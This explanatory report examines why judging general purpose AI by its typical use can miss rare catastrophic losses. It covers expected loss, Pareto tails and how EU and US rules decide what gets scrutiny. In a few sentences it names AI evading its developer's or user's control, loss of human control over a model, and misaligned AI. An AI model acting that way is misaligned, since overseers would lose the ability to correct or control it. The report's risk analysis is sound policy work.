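# Why average-use risk assessments can miss tail catastrophes from general purpose AI

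## What does it mean to judge an AI system by its average use?

General purpose AI can do many different tasks. The most familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can draft letters, write software, translate and answer questions about medicine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments launched at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, contrasts it with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. General purpose AI doesn't have to work with language. A model that predicts the structure of proteins also counts, because researchers can adapt it to predict how proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind.

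Average-use assessment means judging an AI system's risk from its typical or intended applications, or from the average harm in ordinary use. This is a natural approach because most of what people do with AI is harmless. According to *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the vast majority of AI applications present no particular risk. Its examples are spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games. But a general purpose system has very many uses, and a few rare events among them could conceivably cause most of the harm.

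### From one use to thousands

A spam filter can fail either by letting junk through or by hiding a message the recipient wanted. An assessor who checks a few thousand emails will learn most of what there is to know about the filter, and its worst failures will be more severe versions of its ordinary ones. The customer service chatbot on the German list is less simple. Its task is narrow, but the company that runs it may have built it on a general purpose model, which many other companies may also use.

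In *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert describe how a few developers supply the models behind potentially thousands of applications in education, healthcare, finance and other sectors. A shortcoming in one model could therefore reappear in thousands of systems. When they wrote, the models had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now reports more than a billion across its own products, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

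General purpose models are also dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A tool that finds security holes in software helps the people who patch them and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the people who want to break in. This kind of misuse doesn't require a defect in the model, which works as usual for someone with a different aim. An assessment that covers only the intended purpose (in EU law, the use that the provider declares for a system) excludes such misuse.

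### Risk, expected loss and the tail

Risk has two ingredients, the probability of a harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it as the combination of the two, in the text that appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, and Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same definition. Neither definition settles how to do the combining. The commonest method is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected loss:

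expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + …

where each x is a possible loss and each p is the probability of that loss.

The sum covers every possible loss, including losses that have never happened, so a correct expected loss already includes the tail, the rare, extreme end of the distribution. People often complain that averages hide catastrophes, but taken literally, that is wrong about this average. An assessment can miss a catastrophe when it substitutes another figure for the expected loss, such as the harm from typical use. Typical use can mean the most common kind of use (the mode) or the one in the middle when all uses are ranked by harm (the median).

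As an example with invented numbers, suppose that people use a general purpose model a billion times a year and that each ordinary use causes an average of one cent of harm. Usually the harm is a wrong answer that wastes someone's time, but now and then a chatbot promises a customer a refund the company never offered. The ordinary harm comes to $10 million a year. Suppose also that each year brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of a single event that costs $100 billion. That event adds $100 million a year to the expected loss.

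| | Probability in a year | Loss if it happens | Contribution to yearly expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | certain | $10 million | $10 million |
| Rare event | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Total | | | $110 million |

The rare event accounts for ten-elevenths of the expected loss. Yet if its chance stays the same each year and the years are independent, the probability of ten years without it is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. Almost anyone who kept records for a decade would therefore see low losses and conclude that the product was fairly harmless.

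### Three errors

An assessor can go wrong with this model in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

One mistake is to treat the loss from typical use as the expected loss. The assessor studies what people usually do with the model, finds a cent of harm per use, multiplies by a billion uses and reports $10 million a year, which is too low by a factor of eleven. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate covers only the usual uses when the question was about all of them.

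For many quantities this shortcut is harmless. M. E. J. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of human height. The tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, so a typical man's height is a good guide to men's heights in general. The populations of American towns vary far more. The largest is at least 150,000 times the smallest, and multiplying the population of a typical town by the number of towns would badly undercount the country. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its extreme values become rare so slowly that a few of them can dominate the total. Whether AI harms are distributed more like heights or more like town populations is an empirical question.

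A more careful assessor who counts every loss, including disasters, can still go wrong by treating a sample average as the true expected loss. This assessor logs every loss for ten years and divides the total by the number of uses. With 99% probability, the log contains no disaster and the average is one cent per use. In nearly all the remaining cases, it contains exactly one disaster and the average is about $10 per use, some ninety times the true figure of 11 cents. No ten-year log could produce an average of 11 cents. The assessor would have to keep records for 693 years to have an even chance of seeing a disaster.

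A decade without a disaster is only limited evidence of safety. Even if the yearly chance of disaster were 26%, ten years would pass without one about one time in twenty. The record can therefore rule out a very frequent catastrophe, but it barely helps distinguish a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100, or from zero.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss a broader form of this mistake in *Dark Speculation*. They call it the "Lucretius problem", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb. People assume that history has already shown them every kind of harm, and that the worst disaster on record is the worst possible. The paper compares AI with medicines. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so the open question is mostly how often the drug will cause it. The paper argues that, for the most advanced AI, analysts cannot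 even list the relevant events. On that view, the record is short, and nobody knows everything it should also cover.

The invented example also makes the record-keeper's job easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes the model stays the same for ten years. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight), the length of the tasks that agents can finish unaided doubles roughly every four months. Even two-year-old loss data would therefore describe much less capable systems.

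Finally, even an assessor who arrives at exactly 11 cents can go wrong by ignoring that the loss may arrive all at once. If the developer pays 11 cents per use into a fund, one cent covers the ordinary harm and the other ten accumulate against the disaster, at $100 million a year. After ten years the fund holds $1 billion, but if the disaster happens then, the bill is $100 billion. The loss in any year is either $10 million or a little over $100 billion, never the expected $110 million.

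Kaplan and Garrick objected to the mean for this reason in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which draws several of its examples from nuclear power. In their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of damage. Sorting the scenarios by severity and calculating the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage produces a curve. Kaplan and Garrick hold that the risk is the whole curve and that its mean leaves out too much. They prefer "probability and consequence" to "probability times consequence" because the latter, they note, treats an improbable disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match.

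Of the three errors, only this one comes from averaging itself. Looking at more kinds of use, or finding better evidence about rare ones, would bring the $10 million estimate closer to $110 million, but the money would still fall due in a single year. How much that matters depends on who pays. An insurer with thousands of unrelated risks can work fairly close to the mean, because when one client has a disaster, others have quiet years. This no longer holds when a single cause produces losses for many clients together, which insurers call accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes more than 80% of deployments of the underlying models to three providers, so a defect at one of them could hit thousands of policyholders at the same time. According to the same paper, insurers speak of catastrophic risk from roughly the hundreds of millions of dollars upward, and private insurers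 could bear a loss in the low tens of billions, with strain. Beyond that, the cost falls mostly on governments, and the invented $100 billion event is well within that range.

### The argument and its premises

The legal scholar Noam Kolt made an early and full case against judging AI by its everyday harms in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). A black swan, in Taleb's usage, is an extreme event that people fail to predict but find easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argued that proposed AI rules in the United States and Europe addressed immediate harms but largely missed large-scale ones. The first gap he named was general purpose AI, because so many other applications depend on it. He wanted cost-benefit analysis to give more weight to worst-case outcomes. His examples of past black swans were the 2008 recession, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, all from outside AI. Applying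 such lessons to general purpose AI requires four premises, each of which could be false.

The argument depends most on the premise that the harms of general purpose AI are heavy-tailed. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, writes that catastrophic risk modelling concentrates on distributions in which rare extremes dominate the total, but this describes what modellers study and does not measure AI's harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* comes closer to supporting the premise. It claims that reliance on a few providers creates textbook conditions for heavy-tailed losses, though it forecasts higher premiums only if little effort goes into controlling the tail. The invented example cannot support the premise because it assumes that rare events are costly enough to dominate. If the rare event cost $1 billion instead of $100 billion, at the same odds,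 it would add only $1 million to the expected annual harm. An assessor who looked only at ordinary use would then underestimate the total by about 9%, an error most regulators would accept.

The argument also assumes that rare uses or rare failures cause the most extreme harms. The standard example is biological weapons. In Carpenter and colleagues' account of the worry, few people who want to use such a weapon know how to make one, and AI could teach them. One such user among many millions would be enough to cause a catastrophe. But large harms might also build up from common uses. Kolt mentions systems that talk with millions of people and subtly shift their values or votes. If the worst outcomes happen this way, assessments are right to examine ordinary use, and their mistake is measuring it one conversation at a time.

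Another premise is that ordinary assessments miss the dangerous cases. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) supports this by noting that severe behaviour may appear only in a very few edge cases, which makes it hard to sample at all. Bengio and colleagues add that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks. But developers do more than average over everyday use. They hire red teams, groups who attack a model to find its weaknesses. In 2025 several developers also added safeguards against a rare use, because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices build biological weapons. The premise therefore holds to varying degrees, and most strongly for assessments that cover only a system's intended purpose or its record of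 past harm.

The last premise is that a better method of assessment is feasible. Critics of an American reactor safety study objected that no such analysis deserves trust, because any list of accident scenarios is finite while the possibilities are infinite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is incomplete but rejected the conclusion, since the same is true of every alternative to building reactors. They proposed adding a category for everything nobody has thought of and estimating its probability from whatever evidence exists, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. Carpenter and colleagues propose to shrink that category by having one team write detailed stories of catastrophe and insurance underwriters assign a probability and a loss to each. Both methods produce numbers, but it is harder to tell whether those numbers are good enough to act on. If they aren't, an assessor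 who accepts the other three premises may still have nothing firmer to work with than the $10 million figure.

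## Why do laws judge AI by its intended use, and how do they treat rare uses?

Product-safety law starts from a product's intended use. A ladder maker has to show that the ladder will hold a person climbing it, but not that it would be safe as a bridge between two roofs. The EU built its AI Act on this tradition. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) traces the Act to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's standard scheme for regulating products. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) finds the same idea in a February 2020 white paper, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to class an AI application as high-risk according to its sector and intended use.

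A declared purpose limits what an assessor has to check. It also lets the law set stricter requirements for uses with higher stakes, which are often not apparent from a system's mathematics. Boine and Rolnick describe COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It consisted mainly of a statistical regression, a technique that a teacher could also use to guess a new pupil's weight from the pupil's height. A wrong guess about a pupil's weight harms nobody, but COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than comparable white defendants.

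### The case for judging AI by its use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have extended this reasoning to general purpose models. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary and might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's current project. The harm lies in the attachment, which the model drafting the email never receives, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email.

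Narayanan and Kapoor reason the same way about biological weapons. They point out that information about pathogens is already online, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the organism without killing it or infecting oneself, and spreading it. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They would rather put the main defences where attackers act, using email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses against phishing, and checks on the purchase of materials against biological weapons (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). In the same essay, they endorse regulators' emphasis on the use of AI over its development, with exceptions such as transparency rules.

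Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's correction to their own essay supports him. They withdrew sexual images of non-consenting people as an exception to their rule because a model has no way to check consent, but they still think blocking all nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff for developers. Missing context therefore doesn't rule out restricting the model. The decision depends on how much harm comes from refusing innocent requests and how much from granting a harmful one. Refusing to write emails would block countless innocent requests to prevent phishing messages that usually do limited damage individually. Few people have innocent reasons to ask how to make a virus spread more easily,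 and granting a single harmful request might be catastrophic. The argument from context is therefore strong against restricting common, moderately harmful uses, but weaker for rarer and more catastrophic ones.

Defences outside the model have a related weakness. Email filters became good over a couple of decades because engineers could study a steady supply of real attacks. Nobody can learn that way from engineered epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this by proposing that red teams give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, instead of certifying models as safe. But such a warning comes from testing what a model can do, regardless of how people typically use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner builds a policy on this idea. She calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer",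 a limited period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that model-level rules, which apply to a model whatever people use it for, would burden people who cause no harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that an intervention needs stronger justification if it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people other than those who cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software because it could help criminals hide, but encryption later made online banking possible.

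Kapoor and Narayanan also object on practical grounds that such restrictions would not hold. Controls on nuclear weapons work, to the extent they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for longer, a government would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They still expect a rough transition in cybersecurity, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and accept that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They differ from Toner largely over how useful a few months would be. Software companies can patch many holes in that time, but a health system would struggle to prepare for a new disease.

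A deeper disagreement concerns risks that may not exist. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the uncertainty came from imprecise measurements, and more observations resolved it. The chance of nuclear war is uncertain for a different reason, which is that the future is unpredictable, and observation won't settle it. They class a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions) as speculative, like the asteroid strike.

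The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that calling a risk speculative does not justify giving it low priority. Expected-loss calculations support this argument because, while the uncertainty lasts, a 2% chance that comes from ignorance adds as much to the expected loss as a 2% chance that comes from an unsettled future. The distinction still matters for research, which can be especially useful for speculative risks, as telescope observations were for YR4. A later section discusses how much anyone should sacrifice for such small probabilities.

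In September 2022, while the EU was still drafting the Act, ten trade associations led by the software group BSA (2022) urged lawmakers to leave general purpose AI out altogether. They argued that including it would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI, damage open-source development and slow the adoption of AI in Europe. The worry about open source was reasonable, since a volunteer who publishes a small model can't foresee or police what strangers build with it. But calling the AI "low-risk" assumes the point in dispute. A general purpose model is low-risk if judged by its usual uses, but may not be if judged by everything it makes possible. Leaving the duties to the companies that build products on a model also has a practical drawback, because thousands of them may inherit the same flaw from a model they didn't make, as Maham and Küspert's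 account of the industry implies.

The statistical case for judging AI by more than its capabilities comes from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses. Hoffmann derived six routes to harm from an earlier set of over 200 cases and then checked them on a random sample of 200 more, of which 89 involved errors, malfunctions or bias. Many of her examples concern narrow systems. A scheduling program at Starbucks gave workers unpredictable hours and incomes. In Chicago, a system that listens for gunfire sent police out about 70 times a day, and officers became slower to reach people who had called 911. Hoffmann concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities,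 and that context and governance are stronger determinants.

Hoffmann's evidence is good reason to think that rules for the most powerful models would leave most recorded harms untouched. It is much weaker evidence about the tail. A tally counts a bad work schedule and a disaster as one incident each, so the number of incidents could be unrelated to capability even if only highly capable models could cause the worst ones. Hoffmann limits her claim to harm "to date" and notes that the database relies on journalists, over-represents striking stories and misses harms that don't occur as a single event.

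California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut their models down. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He added that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that the bill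 could give the public a false sense of security.

Those two objections call for different remedies. If small models may be dangerous too, the law needs a better measure of danger, which a model's ordinary functions can't provide. The complaint about basic functions also mistakes the bill's target. The bill put its duties on the model's developer because of what else the model might do, not because answering questions about a shop's opening hours becomes dangerous when the chatbot runs on a very large model. Newsom's demand for evidence is harder to dismiss. He agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but insisted on rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Evidence about an event that has never happened has to come from tests and models instead of records, and nobody yet knows how reliable those tests and models are.

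### How the AI Act sorts systems

The Act's definition of risk covers rare disasters as well as common nuisances. But a company that wants to sell an AI system in the EU starts by identifying the system's purpose, not by working out its risk.

Suppose that a company builds a tool on a large language model to rank job applications. It first has to establish the tool's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the evidence of its intentions is what it writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The company then checks that purpose against the Act's prohibitions and its two routes into the high-risk class. One route covers safety components and products that already need an outside inspection under EU product law, such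 as certain medical devices. The other is a list in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and democratic processes

Ranking job applicants is on the list, so the tool is high-risk unless it qualifies for a narrow exemption.

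The company has to carry out a full risk assessment only then. Article 9 requires it to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the tool as intended, such as lower rankings for women. It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a manager might use the applicant scores to decide whom to dismiss. After the tool goes on sale, the company has to keep collecting evidence and update the assessment.

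The Act's misuse duty requires providers to consider uses they neither want nor advertise, and the definition of misuse has no exception for rare ones. But the duty falls under Article 9, which applies only to high-risk systems, and a system becomes high-risk through its product type or its intended purpose. A provider whose system has a harmless purpose therefore has no duty under Article 9 to consider misuse. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it, but a longer list would not entirely solve the problem, because no company will state in its sales materials that its software is meant for building weapons.

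### Why the EU added a tier for models

Boine and Rolnick trace the problem to before the Act existed. The Commission published its white paper in February 2020, and OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular intended purpose, that June. The Commission still kept the white paper's approach when it proposed the Act in April 2021. Boine and Rolnick attribute this to path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to shape later ones. The approach's designers had in mind statistical software such as COMPAS, whose harms came mostly from biased data, and a rule about purpose made sense for that kind of software.

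In their account, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made European policymakers see the gap. The industry letter shows that lawmakers were already discussing general purpose AI two months earlier, but ChatGPT made the issue urgent. The Parliament's version of June 2023 included duties for general purpose systems and for foundation models, as the large models behind them were then called. Industry groups remained opposed, and in November 2023 associations including DOT Europe repeated in *AI Act* (2023) that the Act was meant to regulate uses according to their risk, not types of technology. Boine and Rolnick compared the late additions to fitting "a square peg into a round hole", since the rest of the text still depended on end uses.

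The final law, published in July 2024, regulates AI systems by their risks and general purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. All providers of general purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, though these are lighter for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The law defines systemic risks as those that arise from the most powerful models' capabilities, affect the EU market through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, rights or society, and can spread through the many products built on the models.

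A model enters this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general purpose models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian bill. The provider must then notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. As Carey explains, the Commission can also change the compute threshold, and can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria such as the amount of training data and the model's autonomy.

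A compute threshold is well suited to rare harms because officials can apply it before anyone has used the model, without a record of losses. But compute measures the effort that went into a model, which is only loosely related to the damage the model could do. Narayanan and Kapoor considered the thresholds under discussion in 2024 rather arbitrary. The capability test has a different weakness, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. A model that is alarming today will fall behind them in a year or two without becoming any less dangerous. The fixed compute threshold will usually keep such a model in the tier, unless its developer found a way to train it with less compute.

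Article 55 requires providers in this tier to test their models, including by simulated attack, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out how. The Code is voluntary, though the Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign it. It names four risks that every signatory has to examine:

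- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For each risk, the company has to describe how a model could cause the harm, estimate its probability and severity, and use criteria set in advance to decide whether the risk is acceptable. This resembles the list of scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick recommended, and it starts from possible catastrophes instead of ordinary uses.

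The Code also covers the company's internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's Commitment 8, which requires a company to assign people to oversee systemic risk, take responsibility for it, support and monitor its management, and provide assurance that the arrangements work. The company must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. These rules may matter more for rare harms than for common ones, because customers complain about common faults, but someone at the company has to be assigned to look for dangers that haven't yet materialised.

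Carey doubts that the tier will work as promised. In finance, he notes, systemic risk means failures that spread from one institution to the next, as the 2008 crisis amply showed. The Act stretches the term to cover speculative and diffuse harms, including damage to democracy, so in his view it writes uncertainty into law without reducing it. He also objects that a yes-or-no category abandons the proportionality of the Act's other rules. His first objection describes the Act fairly, but any law on unprecedented harm would have the same problem. Waiting for an AI crisis comparable to 2008 would produce a clearer definition, but only after serious harm had occurred.

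His other two criticisms are more damaging. One is that the Act lets private companies decide much of what systemic risk means. The Code narrows this freedom by naming four risks, but companies still set their own criteria for what is acceptable. The other is that the Act treats systemic risk as a property of models, although harm happens through the systems built on them. For example, a small firm could turn a large model into an agent able to run thousands of online accounts at once. Because the firm didn't build the model, it will usually have no systemic-risk duties, and if its product serves none of the listed high-risk purposes, it has no high-risk duties either. The model's developer is supposed to anticipate such products, but may never learn that this one exists.

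### The rules in late 2026

The European Commission has since tried to narrow the gap with its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider presents a system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A chatbot promoted for any office task could therefore count as high-risk because an employer might use it to screen applicants, even if hardly any employers do.

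The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user of a general purpose system defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it, and may therefore take on the provider's duties. The Act's definition refers to the provider's intention, which favours the Commission, but Article 25 gives DLA Piper some support because it makes a company the legal provider if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. If general purpose chatbots become high-risk systems, the duty to consider foreseeable misuse will apply to them and could extend to dangers well outside the workplace. If the duty falls on each user instead, criminals would be responsible for assessing their own planned misuse, so nobody will assess it.

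The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules that the guidelines interpret, moving the start of the duties for the Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duties for general purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than two years before those for specific uses, although European lawmakers had added them to the Act last, with rare and large harms in view.

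In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which relies on disclosure instead of the earlier bill's liability approach. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state.

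The statute puts numbers on catastrophe. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
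- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition sets a minimum size of harm but no minimum probability beyond the words "foreseeable and material", so it is unclear whether an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would qualify. The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up across many users, such as the gradual shifts in votes or values that worried Kolt. The wording on oversight also seems to exclude a cyberattack that costs $5 billion if a human gang closely directs the AI system, although it would cover a similar attack by an unsupervised system.

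A June 2026 US executive order tells officials to assess AI models' advanced cyber capabilities directly and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the West Point military academy. When an executive order on voluntary testing before release was still only a rumour, Kapoor and Narayanan considered such testing a fairly mild step that could give defenders time to prepare. They worried more about government control over what AI companies may share publicly, and one of their examples was the decision to designate Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk.

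Capability tests can reveal a dangerous use before anyone has tried it, which records of typical use cannot, but they cover only the abilities that officials think to test. Besides the order's cyber threshold, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with the major developers that cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CTC Sentinel points out that officials are only assuming terrorist misuse will fall into one of those categories. Help planning a gun or vehicle attack, for example, would fit none of them well.

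The table sets out what brings a model or system under scrutiny in each regime, and which rare events could still escape it.

| Regime | Trigger for scrutiny | Rare events it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Use: the intended purpose or type of product | Catastrophic misuse of a system whose stated purpose is harmless |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Capability, presumed from compute above 10²⁵ operations | Harm from a cheaply trained model, or from a product whose maker has no systemic-risk duties |
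| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Compute above 10²⁶ operations and training cost above $100 million | Harm from smaller, specialised models |
| California SB 53 | Compute above 10²⁶ operations, developer revenue for the heaviest duties, and size of harm | Harm spread over many incidents; cyberattacks under close human direction |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Capability in cyberattack | Harms unrelated to cyberattack |

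## What goes wrong with averages when losses are heavy-tailed?

The invented $100 billion event had only one possible size, but real disasters come in many. How reliable an average is depends on how quickly the odds fall as the size grows. A few hundred observations are enough for a reliable average if the odds fall fast, as they do for human height. If they fall slowly, even a long record usually gives an average that is too low.

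### The Pareto distribution

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution takes its name from Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist who studied the distribution of wealth. Suppose that no loss is smaller than 1, in some convenient unit, and that the probability of a loss X larger than x is

P(X > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1

where a is the tail exponent. A lower a means a heavier tail. If a = 1.2, about one loss in 16 is larger than 10, one in 250 is larger than 100 and one in 4,000 is larger than 1,000. Every tenfold increase in size makes a loss about 16 times rarer, however large it already was.

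The median loss is the value of x at which x^(−1.2) equals ½, which is 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. The mean depends much more on the tail, as we can see by dividing losses into bands from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Losses in each band are twice as large as those in the band below but 2^a times as rare, so the band contributes 2^(1−a) times as much to the expected loss. This factor is below 1 when a is above 1, so the contributions shrink geometrically and have a finite sum. When a is 1 or less, they never shrink, and the sum is infinite.

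Calculus gives the exact value. The mean is the area under the graph of P(X > x), which is 1 for the stretch from 0 to 1 and 1/(a − 1) for everything beyond:

mean = 1 + 1/(a − 1) = a/(a − 1) if a > 1, and infinite if a ≤ 1

With a = 1.2, the mean is 6, more than three times the median, and 88% of losses are smaller than the mean. Each band contributes 87% as much as the one below it, so even very large, rare losses matter to the total.

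The same reasoning applies to the variance, which averages the squared distance from the mean. Doubling a loss quadruples its square, so the factor from one band to the next becomes 2^(2−a), and the variance is finite only if a is above 2. The usual margin of error, and the rule that four times as much data halves it, both assume a finite variance.

Newman derives that, for a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a, the worst fraction p of losses accounts for a share p^((a−1)/a) of the total. When a = 1.2, that share is the sixth root of p, so the worst 1% of losses account for about 46% of the harm and the worst 0.1% for about 32%. The smaller half of the losses accounts for only 11%.

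Newman also estimates the typical size of the largest of n losses by finding the size that one loss in n exceeds. For the Pareto distribution, this is n^(1/a). *Power-laws in economy and finance* gives the same growth rate for the gap between the largest fortune and a typical one. By comparison, an exponential distribution with the same mean of 6 has a tail that falls much faster, with P(X > x) = e^(−x/6).

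| | Pareto, a = 1.2 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 |
| Median | 1.78 | 4.16 |
| Share of total from the worst 1% | 46% | 5.6% |
| Share of total from the worst 0.1% | 32% | 0.8% |
| Typical largest of 1,000 losses | 316 | 41 |
| Typical largest of 1,000,000 losses | 100,000 | 83 |

When the number of losses grows from a thousand to a million, the largest loss doubles if losses follow an exponential distribution, but becomes about 316 times as big if they follow a Pareto distribution.

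### Why the sample average usually falls short

If an analyst has a record of 1,000 Pareto losses and the largest is 316, losses above 316 are the worst 0.1%. About a third of the expected loss therefore comes from events larger than any in the record. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, calls this part the hidden tail. His example is again the Lucretius problem, in which a planner builds levees to hold only the worst flood on record.

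The analyst's average would be about 4.4, compared with a true mean of 6. Losses below 316 contribute 4.1 and the largest loss adds another 0.3. In some records, the average is too high instead. About one record in 63 includes a loss above 10,000, which alone adds at least 10 to the average. Across many records, these occasional large overestimates cancel the frequent underestimates, so the sample average is unbiased in the technical sense. But an analyst normally has only one record, and as records get longer, the probability that the average is too low approaches 1/a, or five in six when a = 1.2.

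More data helps, but slowly. For a record of n losses, the share of the expected loss that comes from losses larger than the typical maximum is n^(−1/6). A record of a million losses therefore still misses about 10% of the expected loss, and halving the missing share takes 64 times as many losses. For the exponential distribution, a record of 1,000 losses misses less than 1%.

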